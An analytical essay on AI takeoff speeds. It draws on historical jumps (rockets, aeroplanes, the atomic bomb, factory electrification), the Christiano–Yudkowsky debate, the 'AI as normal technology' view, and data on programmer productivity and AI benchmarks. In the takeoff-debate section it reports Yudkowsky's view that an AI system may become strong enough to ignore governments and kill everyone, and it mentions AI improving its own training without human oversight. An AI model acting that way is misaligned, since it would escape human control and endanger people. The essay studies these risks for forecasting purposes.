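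Ballistic missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile has power only at the start of its flight and then coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. It needs to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The fastest aircraft to have carried a load across by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Rockets could therefore improve a little every year and still cause a jump of several centuries' worth of progress as soon as one had enough range. Grace points out that anyone who plotted the speed of rockets in 1950 could have seen that they were approaching the threshold and predicted roughly how large the jump would be.

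## The first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb

Aeroplanes and atomic bombs both caused clear jumps in AI Impacts' study, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but people use them to support opposite forecasts about AI. Those who expect gradual change point out that the first aeroplane was feeble and that aeroplanes took decades to matter, while those who expect sudden change point out that the second atomic explosion destroyed a city.

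### The Wright Flyer and the decades after it

Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Ohio, made four flights in North Carolina on 17 December 1903. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, or about ten miles an hour over the ground, against a strong headwind. A gust then overturned their aeroplane, the Flyer, and it never flew again.

The Wright brothers estimated they had spent less than $1,000. Perhaps a few dozen people in Europe and America were working seriously on powered flight at the time. The US War Department had given $50,000 to one of them, the astronomer Samuel Langley, whose aeroplane fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

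By 1905 the Wrights could stay in the air for 39 minutes, and in 1909 the US Army bought its first aeroplane. Armies began the First World War using aircraft mainly as scouts. According to HistoryNet, many military aircraft came to be designed as fighters during the war, and by the Second World War air power had transformed strategy and tactics. Commercial success took longer, and aviation historians often call the DC-3, which entered service in 1936, the first airliner that could make a profit from passengers alone.

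The DC-3 came 33 years after the Flyer, and spending on aircraft had grown enormously. The United States spent about $45 billion on military aircraft in the Second World War, roughly 45 million times what the Wrights had spent on theirs, without adjusting for inflation. Aircraft mostly improved gradually. AI Impacts found that the airspeed record jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend only once between 1903 and 1976, when a British jet put it 19 years ahead in 1956.

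### A bomb 4,500 times as powerful as TNT

Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. Weight for weight, it was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT.

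AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the atomic bomb was a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. Gunpowder is about half as powerful as TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 was a little less than twice as powerful as TNT. Explosives had improved just over threefold in about 1,100 years, which is one doubling about every 650 years. Reaching 4,500 times the power of TNT would take just over eleven more doublings, or roughly 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years.

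The jump was so large because chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear weapons release it by splitting or joining atomic nuclei, which a much stronger force holds together. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. The weakest nuclear material holds more than 580,000, with nothing in between.

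A powerful source of energy does not guarantee a powerful first machine. The first jet cars to break the land speed record were only a little faster than cars with piston engines. But a nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. This requires a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, called the critical mass. Grace concluded that feeble nuclear weapons were basically impossible. A reader rightly objected that the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

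By cost, the first atomic bombs were no clear improvement. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of the energy in one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including the cost of the whole project | $111,000 |
| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

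These figures are rough. The $16,800 is based on the pilot's remark to an admiral, just before take-off, that the Nagasaki bomb had cost about $25 million. The TNT and ammonium nitrate prices cover only the chemicals, whereas the nuclear figures cover complete bombs, so ordinary bombs cost more than the table shows.

Energy is also a poor measure of destruction, because a single huge blast wastes much of its force on what it has already flattened. American investigators estimated after the war that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima as one aircraft with a bomb equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT. Ordinary bombs would have done about seven times as much damage per ton of TNT equivalent, but they would have needed 219 more aircraft and crews. On such estimates, the atomic bomb may have been somewhat cheaper or somewhat more expensive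 than ordinary bombing, but its gain in damage per dollar was nowhere near its gain in explosive power by weight.

The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90% of which went to factories and nuclear material. Developing and building the B-29, the bomber that carried the weapon, cost more.

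### What people knew in 1935

Physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms could release decades before the first atomic bomb. In 1903, the year of the Wrights' first flights, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. In 1901, H. G. Wells had thought a successful aeroplane might be almost fifty years away, and in 1914 he put "atomic bombs" into a novel.

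Hardly anyone knew of a way to release that energy quickly. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards and applied for a patent, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. In his Nobel lecture in December 1935, Frédéric Joliot raised the possibility of explosive chain reactions. Chemists in Berlin split uranium three years later. According to Grace, most physicists came to believe nuclear weapons were possible in about 1939.

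A well-informed person in 1935 could therefore have said roughly how powerful an atomic bomb would be, but had little reason to expect one within ten years. The war sped up its development. Grace suggests that the United States was willing to pay more to get the bomb sooner, up to the point where it was no better value than ordinary weapons, which would explain why the costs in the table are so close. She calls her explanation speculative, and it doesn't account for the coincidence that the discovery came just before the largest war in history.

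### How slow is a slow takeoff?

In September 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several days in an online chat room about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They often returned to the examples of the aeroplane and the atomic bomb (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Both men consider advanced AI dangerous, but they disagree about how much warning people will get, and so about whether anyone will be able to test safety methods on weaker systems first.

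In 2018, Christiano proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, and doubling in four years would require about 19% a year. AI Impacts used a general form of this test to look for abrupt accelerations in the past.

| Growth in successive years | Output multiplied over the four years before it doubles in one | Takeoff |
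|---|---|---|
| 3%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 2.2 | Slow |
| 3%, 3%, 10%, 32%, 100% | 1.5 | Fast |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 100% | 1.1 | Fast |

In the first row, the world economy goes within five years from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year, and Christiano's test still counts this as slow. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* reaches a similar result by treating AI as a perfect substitute for human workers. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in the year that AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1% as much as people, so total output roughly doubled over those four years. A slow takeoff could therefore begin when AI's output is still too small to notice in the economic figures.

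Yudkowsky's main objection is that economic output is a poor measure of AI progress. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI systems from changing the economy much, however capable they are. A company can design a vaccine in a day, for instance, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI system becomes strong enough to ignore governments and kills everyone. Christiano's test would count that as a fast takeoff.

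He is right that the test combines two things, how fast AI improves and how fast people adopt it. AI could improve smoothly for years and still fail the test because companies adopted it late and all at once. Christiano accepted a version of this, saying that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. He is also unsure of his forecast, and gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten.

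### Whether money makes progress smooth

Christiano argues that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a technology as it becomes more valuable. They make the easy improvements early, so by the time a technology matters, its next improvement is usually small. Large jumps can still happen in areas where few people work, but few people work there because the results aren't worth much yet.

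The Flyer fits Christiano's gradual view well. He said that it had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation turned into an industry in the process. He thinks AI had already become an industry by 2021. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, described the disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". Christiano called the bomb the outer limit of what looks plausible, and argued that even it was less sudden than what Yudkowsky expects from AI. The country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. If the Americans had spent a few more years and a few tens of billions of today's dollars on the bomb, he thought, they would have had a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an absurd one.

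Yudkowsky answered that the amount of effort in a field depends on how broadly one defines the field. Few people were trying to fly in 1903, but railway companies and shipbuilders were spending vast sums on moving people, and that spending did not make flight arrive more gradually. Similarly, armies had spent heavily on weapons for centuries before physicists built the first atomic pile. He thinks inventors often succeed because they know something that most investors do not, which he calls a secret, a term from the investor Peter Thiel.

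This is a strong reply to anyone who simply points to the total spent on AI. Spending makes progress smooth only if it goes to the methods that lead to the most capable systems. Christiano's forecast therefore depends on AI companies already improving the kind of system that will eventually transform the economy. If a small group can build that system by a method the large companies have neglected, the companies' billions will not prevent a jump, just as the railways' investments did not prevent the Flyer.

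But a sudden advance from a neglected field is harmless if the first version is weak. Yudkowsky needs an example of an invention that came from outside the main effort and was powerful straight away, and neither the Flyer nor the bomb qualifies. The Flyer came from a bicycle workshop but could barely leave the ground. The bomb was powerful on its first use, but it came from one of the largest projects of the war. When Christiano asked for technologies other than nuclear weapons with the kind of impact Yudkowsky had in mind, Yudkowsky offered the Flyer again and said he expects AI to be different from earlier technologies.

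### Thresholds, and the one that humans crossed

Yudkowsky argues that small improvements in a design need not bring small improvements in what it does. The Wrights tested several kites and gliders before the Flyer, but none of them flew under power at 80% of the Flyer's speed. A design that needs 20 ideas may do nothing useful with only 19 of them.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is the first atomic pile, a stack of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago stadium in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If every 1,000 splits cause 999 more, the reaction shrinks to 37% of its strength after 1,000 rounds and has almost stopped after 10,000. If they cause 1,001, it grows 2.7-fold after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000-fold after 10,000. A 0.2% difference in the number of new splits therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or runs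 away. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could behave like this, and that systems that are mediocre at improving themselves might appear only a month, or even an hour, before excellent ones.

Grace observes that this threshold is unrelated to the 7,000-year jump in the power of explosives. The jump came from the energy inside atomic nuclei, and it would have been just as large if the pile had crossed its threshold slowly. People who cite "the bomb" as a precedent for AI should say which feature they mean, since evidence for one does not support the other.

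The pile was also less of a surprise than it sounds. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer, and he worked out beforehand which layer would start the reaction. A pile also has a threshold because it constantly loses neutrons, and Alexander sees nothing equivalent in AI research. Any system that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold in some sense, so what matters is how long each improvement takes. He also notes that junior staff do much of the work in some laboratories without being able to do all of it, which suggests that AI could take over research in stages. If so, Christiano's picture is the more natural one. In it, AI capabilities double in a year while people do the research, then in six months and then in three as AI takes over.

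Yudkowsky's example of a threshold that did change the world is the emergence of human beings. He thinks chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, yet they have had far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. Evolution adds only a modest number of genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have enabled it to do chemistry and build spacecraft, which no ancestor ever needed to do. According to Alexander, the number of neurons increased by a similar factor from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to anything like technology.

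Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for becoming scientists. Their skill with tools and culture improved only when it happened to help with that. Abilities that aren't being selected for can change abruptly. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to hire salespeople, so its sales jump when it finally hires some. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they are much less likely to leave an easy and enormous improvement unused.

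That reply weakens the comparison considerably, and Alexander says it persuaded him to give the chimpanzees less weight, but the comparison still has some value. Human evolution proves that general intelligence is possible and that a modest change to an existing brain can produce it. It does not show whether engineers who are looking for general intelligence will find it in one step or in many. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who also took part, described another reading of the same history, in which human brains merely became good enough for knowledge to accumulate from one generation to the next, and people used that knowledge to build the spacecraft.

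Past technology does little to settle this, because the two men agree about most of it. Christiano complained that batteries, solar panels and microscopes make unremarkable progress every year, and that Yudkowsky must expect this too or he would be constantly surprised. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He expects the trends to continue until AI crosses its threshold, so ordinary years are only weak evidence against his view.

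### What someone in 1800 should have expected

Shah had reviewed Sempere's list of big jumps. In a later part of the discussion, recorded by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he supposed that 1 technology in 20 has a sudden and large effect. On that assumption, someone who knows nothing else about a new technology should give it a 5% chance of such an effect. Details can raise or lower the figure, but Shah saw no detail about AI that should move it far.

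Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected with a story. In it, an alien tells you in 1800 that people will one day use completely new physics to build a bomb that can destroy a city. You want to know whether the bomb might also set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. Bensinger argued that the answer depends on physics, so you should try to learn about the physics. You would learn almost nothing about it from the past sizes of ships and buildings.

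Shah agreed that new physics is a good reason to move away from 5%, though he would not have discarded past cases altogether. He doubted that AI involves anything comparable. He compared human-level AI to the first ordinary bomb large enough to demolish a football stadium, a point on a continuous scale where nobody would expect anything strange to happen. He also defended starting from a general rate with an example. Knowing nothing about a woman called Alice, one can sensibly bet that she has no fake skeleton hidden in her house, but learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween would be a good reason to change the bet.

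Bensinger thought AI was already a special case, because people are trying to build something that can do what human minds do, and human minds have taken over the world once. He said that worrying about how rarely inventions take over the world is like standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. The comparison assumes that people are building "a machine that thinks like a person", but AI could turn out to be a series of increasingly useful programs with no single point at which it becomes a new kind of thing.

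Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Bensinger was dismissing history too quickly, and listed three ways in which past inventions could still be informative:

- Two fields may resemble each other at a deep level, as when the same laws of statistics apply to both. Ngo found Bensinger's case against this kind of inference fairly compelling.
- All inventions come from human beings, whose great leaps of insight are rare. If there is a route to advanced AI that needs no such leap, people are more likely to take it.
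- Forecasters are human too. If they usually exaggerate how different a new technology will be from the old, they are probably doing so again.

Bensinger replied that neither the rarity of insight nor the habit of exaggeration would help anyone in 1800 estimate the force of a nuclear explosion. He is right about the force, but how suddenly a technology arrives also depends on how many steps inventors need to reach it, and their past record is direct evidence about that. Ngo's second point therefore bears on the route to powerful AI, even if it doesn't help predict what such a system could do. His third point is weaker, because people have also badly underestimated new technologies, as Kaempffert did with computers.

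Shah's estimate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If some feature of AI were ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, the odds would become 10 to 19, or about 34%. New physics alone probably doesn't justify a factor that large. For example, the first laser, in 1960, made light in a way that no lamp had, but for years people called it a solution looking for a problem.

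Another difficulty with Bensinger's advice is that nobody in 1800 could have followed it very far, because scientists did not discover radioactivity until 1896. Before then, an honest attempt to reason about the physics would have ended in a wide range of guesses, which is roughly what Bensinger recommends. He would accept someone in 1800 suspecting that the bomb would not destroy the Earth, but not confidently claiming it. The dialogue *uncontrollable super powerful explosives* similarly sets the dispute before anyone has discovered nuclear physics, and its author asks readers to judge the arguments by what the speakers could have known.

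Physicists eventually faced the alien's question in 1942, when Edward Teller, who was working on the bomb, asked whether it might ignite the nitrogen in the air. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly would not, and a longer report in 1946 reached the same conclusion. They settled the question by studying the reaction itself, as Bensinger says they should, and their answer was the more likely one given Shah's 5%.

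Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would allow a similar calculation for AI, so forecasters have to rely partly on past cases. Shah's low figure is reasonable as long as more capable systems keep coming from larger and better versions of existing ones. It would stop being reasonable if researchers found a fundamentally different method, or if ordinary scaling produced a large new ability that no earlier system had shown even in part.

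## Electric power: a quick invention and a slow effect

Unlike the Wright Flyer, the electric motor was useful almost from the start. Factories probably began running machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electricity. Yet in 1899 motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, and the large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s.

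The economic historian Paul David made this delay well known in 1990 with a short paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is a machine that generates electricity). Economists were puzzled that productivity was still growing slowly even though companies had bought so many computers. David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. New York and London had power stations by about 1881, according to History News Network, but businesses still showed few gains in efficiency in 1900. Hardly any homes had electricity by then.

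### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the energy researcher Warren Devine used engineering journals of the time to work out what happened inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned long steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and a single breakdown could stop a whole floor.

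At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

In the 1890s some factories began using group drive, in which a smaller motor powered each group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops, and each motor turned its own short shaft. Managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so total costs fell by less than 1%.

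The last step, called unit drive, was to put a motor on every machine and remove the shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could carry loads overhead, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights because they no longer held up heavy shafting. Companies building new factories increasingly chose a single storey, with materials moving in a line from one machine to the next. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), employers also put a higher value on reliable workers who stayed for years, because a stoppage could now disrupt the whole flow of work.

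In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His figures probably overstate the typical gain, because they came from manufacturers who were pleased with their new motors. But even a third of the reported gain would have been worth far more than any saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

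### Why the gains came in the 1920s

The table's figures for productivity and the electric share of factory power come from *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), an earlier version of Devine's work. The growth rates are calculated from its index numbers.

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Yearly growth in output per hour of work, previous ten years | Yearly growth in output per unit of capital, previous ten years |
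|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% | −1.0% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% | 4.3% |

Engineers were already arguing for unit drive in the 1890s. Devine gives several reasons why it took another generation to spread. Most factories with motors still had to generate their own electricity in 1909, and power companies became the main suppliers only in the following decade. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine ran on line shafts until 1962.

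David and Wright emphasise this last reason. Unit drive was most profitable in new buildings, and companies built many new factories during the investment boom of the 1920s. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital together) had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades. It then rose 76% between 1919 and 1929, a gain that would have taken more than 55 years at the old rate. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

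Electricity is therefore evidence that slow adoption does not guarantee gradual effects. The surge took a decade, so it was an acceleration rather than a discontinuity. But someone in 1919 who extrapolated from the previous thirty years of factory productivity would not have predicted it.

Electricity's contribution to the surge is uncertain. The electric share of power rose most between 1909 and 1919, when productivity was growing slowly. This fits the view that new layouts mattered more than the motors. But nobody collected figures on how many factories had adopted unit drive, so Devine had to infer its timing from textbooks and engineers' debates. Employers also had a strong reason to use labour better, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial workers' inflation-adjusted hourly pay was 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright credit both electrification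 and higher wages. They also found that industries that electrified more made larger gains in output per unit of capital, although better management could explain both.

David's comparison with computers has held up only in part. American productivity growth did speed up in the mid-1990s, but it slowed again after about 2004, whereas the surge of the 1920s began half a century of fast growth. David also, unavoidably, chose electricity knowing that it had eventually raised productivity, and a technology that never does so looks much the same in its first twenty years. The history of the dynamo shows that a slow start is weak evidence against a later transformation, though a slow start is no reason to expect one either.

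In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David described the dynamo and the computer as "general purpose engines". Economists now speak of general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy, plenty of room for improvement, and strong links with other inventions that make them more valuable. One group of economists used such criteria to list waterwheels, steam, electricity, railways, lasers and the internet, among others. David and Wright worried that the list was growing too long and that history might be too short to contain so many revolutions. The label also gives little indication of how quickly a technology will spread, because those on the list took very different lengths of time to do so.

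### How long inventions take to reach other countries

David studied one technology, mostly in one country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster.

An earlier version of their study, in an article quoted by the Foresight Institute, put the average adoption lag at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so lags of ten years and of eighty were both fairly common. It also found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. That trend cannot continue for long, because it would cut a 47-year lag to four years over a century and to less than zero a decade after that. The lag probably has shortened, but the trend can't be used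 to predict when countries will adopt AI. Some of the measured shortening may also come from selection, since a recent invention gets onto a list of important technologies only if it has already spread.

Later research found similar patterns. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer ones, in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

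But a technology can arrive in a country long before most people use it well. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper estimates that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. American factories had motors in 1883 and made their largest gains about forty years later, so even a technology that arrives quickly may be slow to bring benefits.

### AI as normal technology

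The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI, electricity and the internet "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its application in products and from its adoption. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and he uses factory electrification as his model for the last stage.

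On this view, faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that they would still expect slow effects even if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it. They also think AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, and leaves the real obstacles in place.

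Their position on self-improving AI has shifted in emphasis. In 2025 they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. They conceded only in a footnote that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) made this exception part of the main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and naming self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

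In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published the latest statement of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit its pace more than AI's capabilities do. They say many heads of AI companies believe instead that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside.

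### A billion users and 30% more releases

More than a billion people were using AI by December 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Electricity spread far more slowly, partly because companies had to build power stations and run wires to every customer. People use AI on phones and computers they already own. Lack of supply, one of the main causes of electricity's delay in Devine's account, is therefore mostly not a problem for ordinary users of AI.

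Narayanan and Kapoor responded to an earlier version of this point by saying that "deployment is not diffusion". They argued that what matters is how long people use AI and for what. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had been available for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. That slowdown was a poor guide to the later growth of AI use, but their distinction is still sound, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, just as a mill with one motor in the basement counted as electrified.

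Software development is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete whole tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

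| Stage of the work | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. Suppose that code and review both start at 1 and matter equally. Output is then:

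output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. If AI doubles both code and review, output doubles.

Extra releases may not benefit anyone, either. The study also covers four large app marketplaces. Most of them had more new apps from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be making a larger difference, and it measures quality only indirectly.

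The gain from a new technology also depends on its users' skill. Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. As with electric motors before the 1920s, the share of work done with the new technology was a poor measure of the gain. Most of today's coding agents arrived after the study's data end, so the 3.6% figure is out of date, though the difference between the groups may not be.

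Overall, the evidence from software supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present. But a 30% rise in releases within about four years is large compared with the early effect of electricity, which had barely changed factory productivity after sixteen years.

### Whether AI can do the reorganising

The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity could not redesign a factory. Engineers had to work out the new layouts, and owners had to learn from them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free, because customers did not get the full benefit without expert help. If AI can do the work of those engineers, every customer could have expert help at once, and the delay before the technology has its effect could shrink.

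In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says he thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. He sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any given task, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train AI on the recordings. AI would then supply both the code and the review in the formula above, and the bottleneck would disappear.

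This objection is serious because it concerns the cause of the delay rather than its length in earlier cases. But a lack of ability was only part of what slowed electrification. Owners in 1910 kept their old factories because they still made money, and better advice would not have changed that. Companies also need permission to build, and regulators, courts and customers may insist that a person take responsibility, even when AI does the work better.

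Competition from new companies could weaken some of these obstacles. Unit drive spread largely through new factories, and a new company built around AI would not have to persuade anyone to give up old habits. It could start sooner than a factory owner could in 1910, because much office work needs no special building. Competition would help less in hospitals or power grids, where newcomers face the same rules as existing operators.

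How 2050 compares with 1950 depends heavily on the length of the delay. The surge in factory productivity began about 36 years after the first factory motor. If the same delay followed ChatGPT, AI's surge would begin in about 2058, too late to affect the comparison. Half that delay would move the start to about 2040.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes several tests for whether AI is a normal technology or a break with the past. One is whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The second test is too coarse for this dispute, because it would count a five-year transformation as normal even though that would be extraordinarily fast compared with electricity.

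Slow growth over the next few years would not settle much either, because both sides can accept a gradual start. They disagree about whether better AI shortens the later stages. The study of programmers offers some early evidence. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10%, a quarter as much. With all three kinds of tool, releases rose a sixth as much as commits. Better tools did increase the final output, but by less relative to the increase in commits.

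If that share keeps falling as models improve, or if companies gain only after people spend years reorganising them, Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes more likely. Their critics' view would become more likely if releases began to rise as fast as commits without more human reviewers, and if people used the extra software. The strongest evidence for the critics would be productivity rising in nearly every industry at once by the early 2030s, as it did in the 1920s.

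## Artificial intelligence since 2012: smooth trends and sudden results

AI Impacts, which measured ships and explosives, also measured AI programs that label images and ones that play chess. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either, although both produced results that startled the public. Since then, researchers' measures of AI have still mostly changed steadily, while particular abilities have seemed to arrive all at once.

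### Image recognition and chess

Teams in the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, built programs to label photographs. A program had five guesses per photograph and failed only if all five were wrong. The best program failed on 28.2% of images in 2010 and about 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections), failed on 16.4%. Many researchers date the current era of AI from that result.

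The size of AlexNet's jump depends on how one measures improvement. The last column gives the figures in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, and the other columns show where those figures come from.

| Measure | Gain in 2010–2011 | Gain in 2011–2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | Errors fell by 9% | Errors fell by 36% | 4 |
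| Images labelled per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

The earlier trend rests on only two years of data, so a single slow or fast year could distort it. AlexNet would have been less than a year ahead if the error rate had really been falling by 5 points a year, and about eight years ahead if it had been falling by 1 point a year. Even eight years is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

AlexNet matters mainly as the start of a faster trend. At the rate of improvement before 2012, the best program would still have failed on about 18% of images in 2015. The actual winner that year failed on 3.6%. The better of two people who tried the same task failed on 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

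Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the best rating rising steadily from 1984 to 2018, with one notable jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. Part of that jump came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to faster computers the same year it began rating a much stronger program.

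To the public, progress in computer chess looked far less gradual. The world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an upgraded version in 1997. Steady progress can look sudden because people remember the match in which a program first won. A program that starts 200 rating points below the champion and gains 50 a year goes from scoring 24% against him to scoring 76% within eight years.

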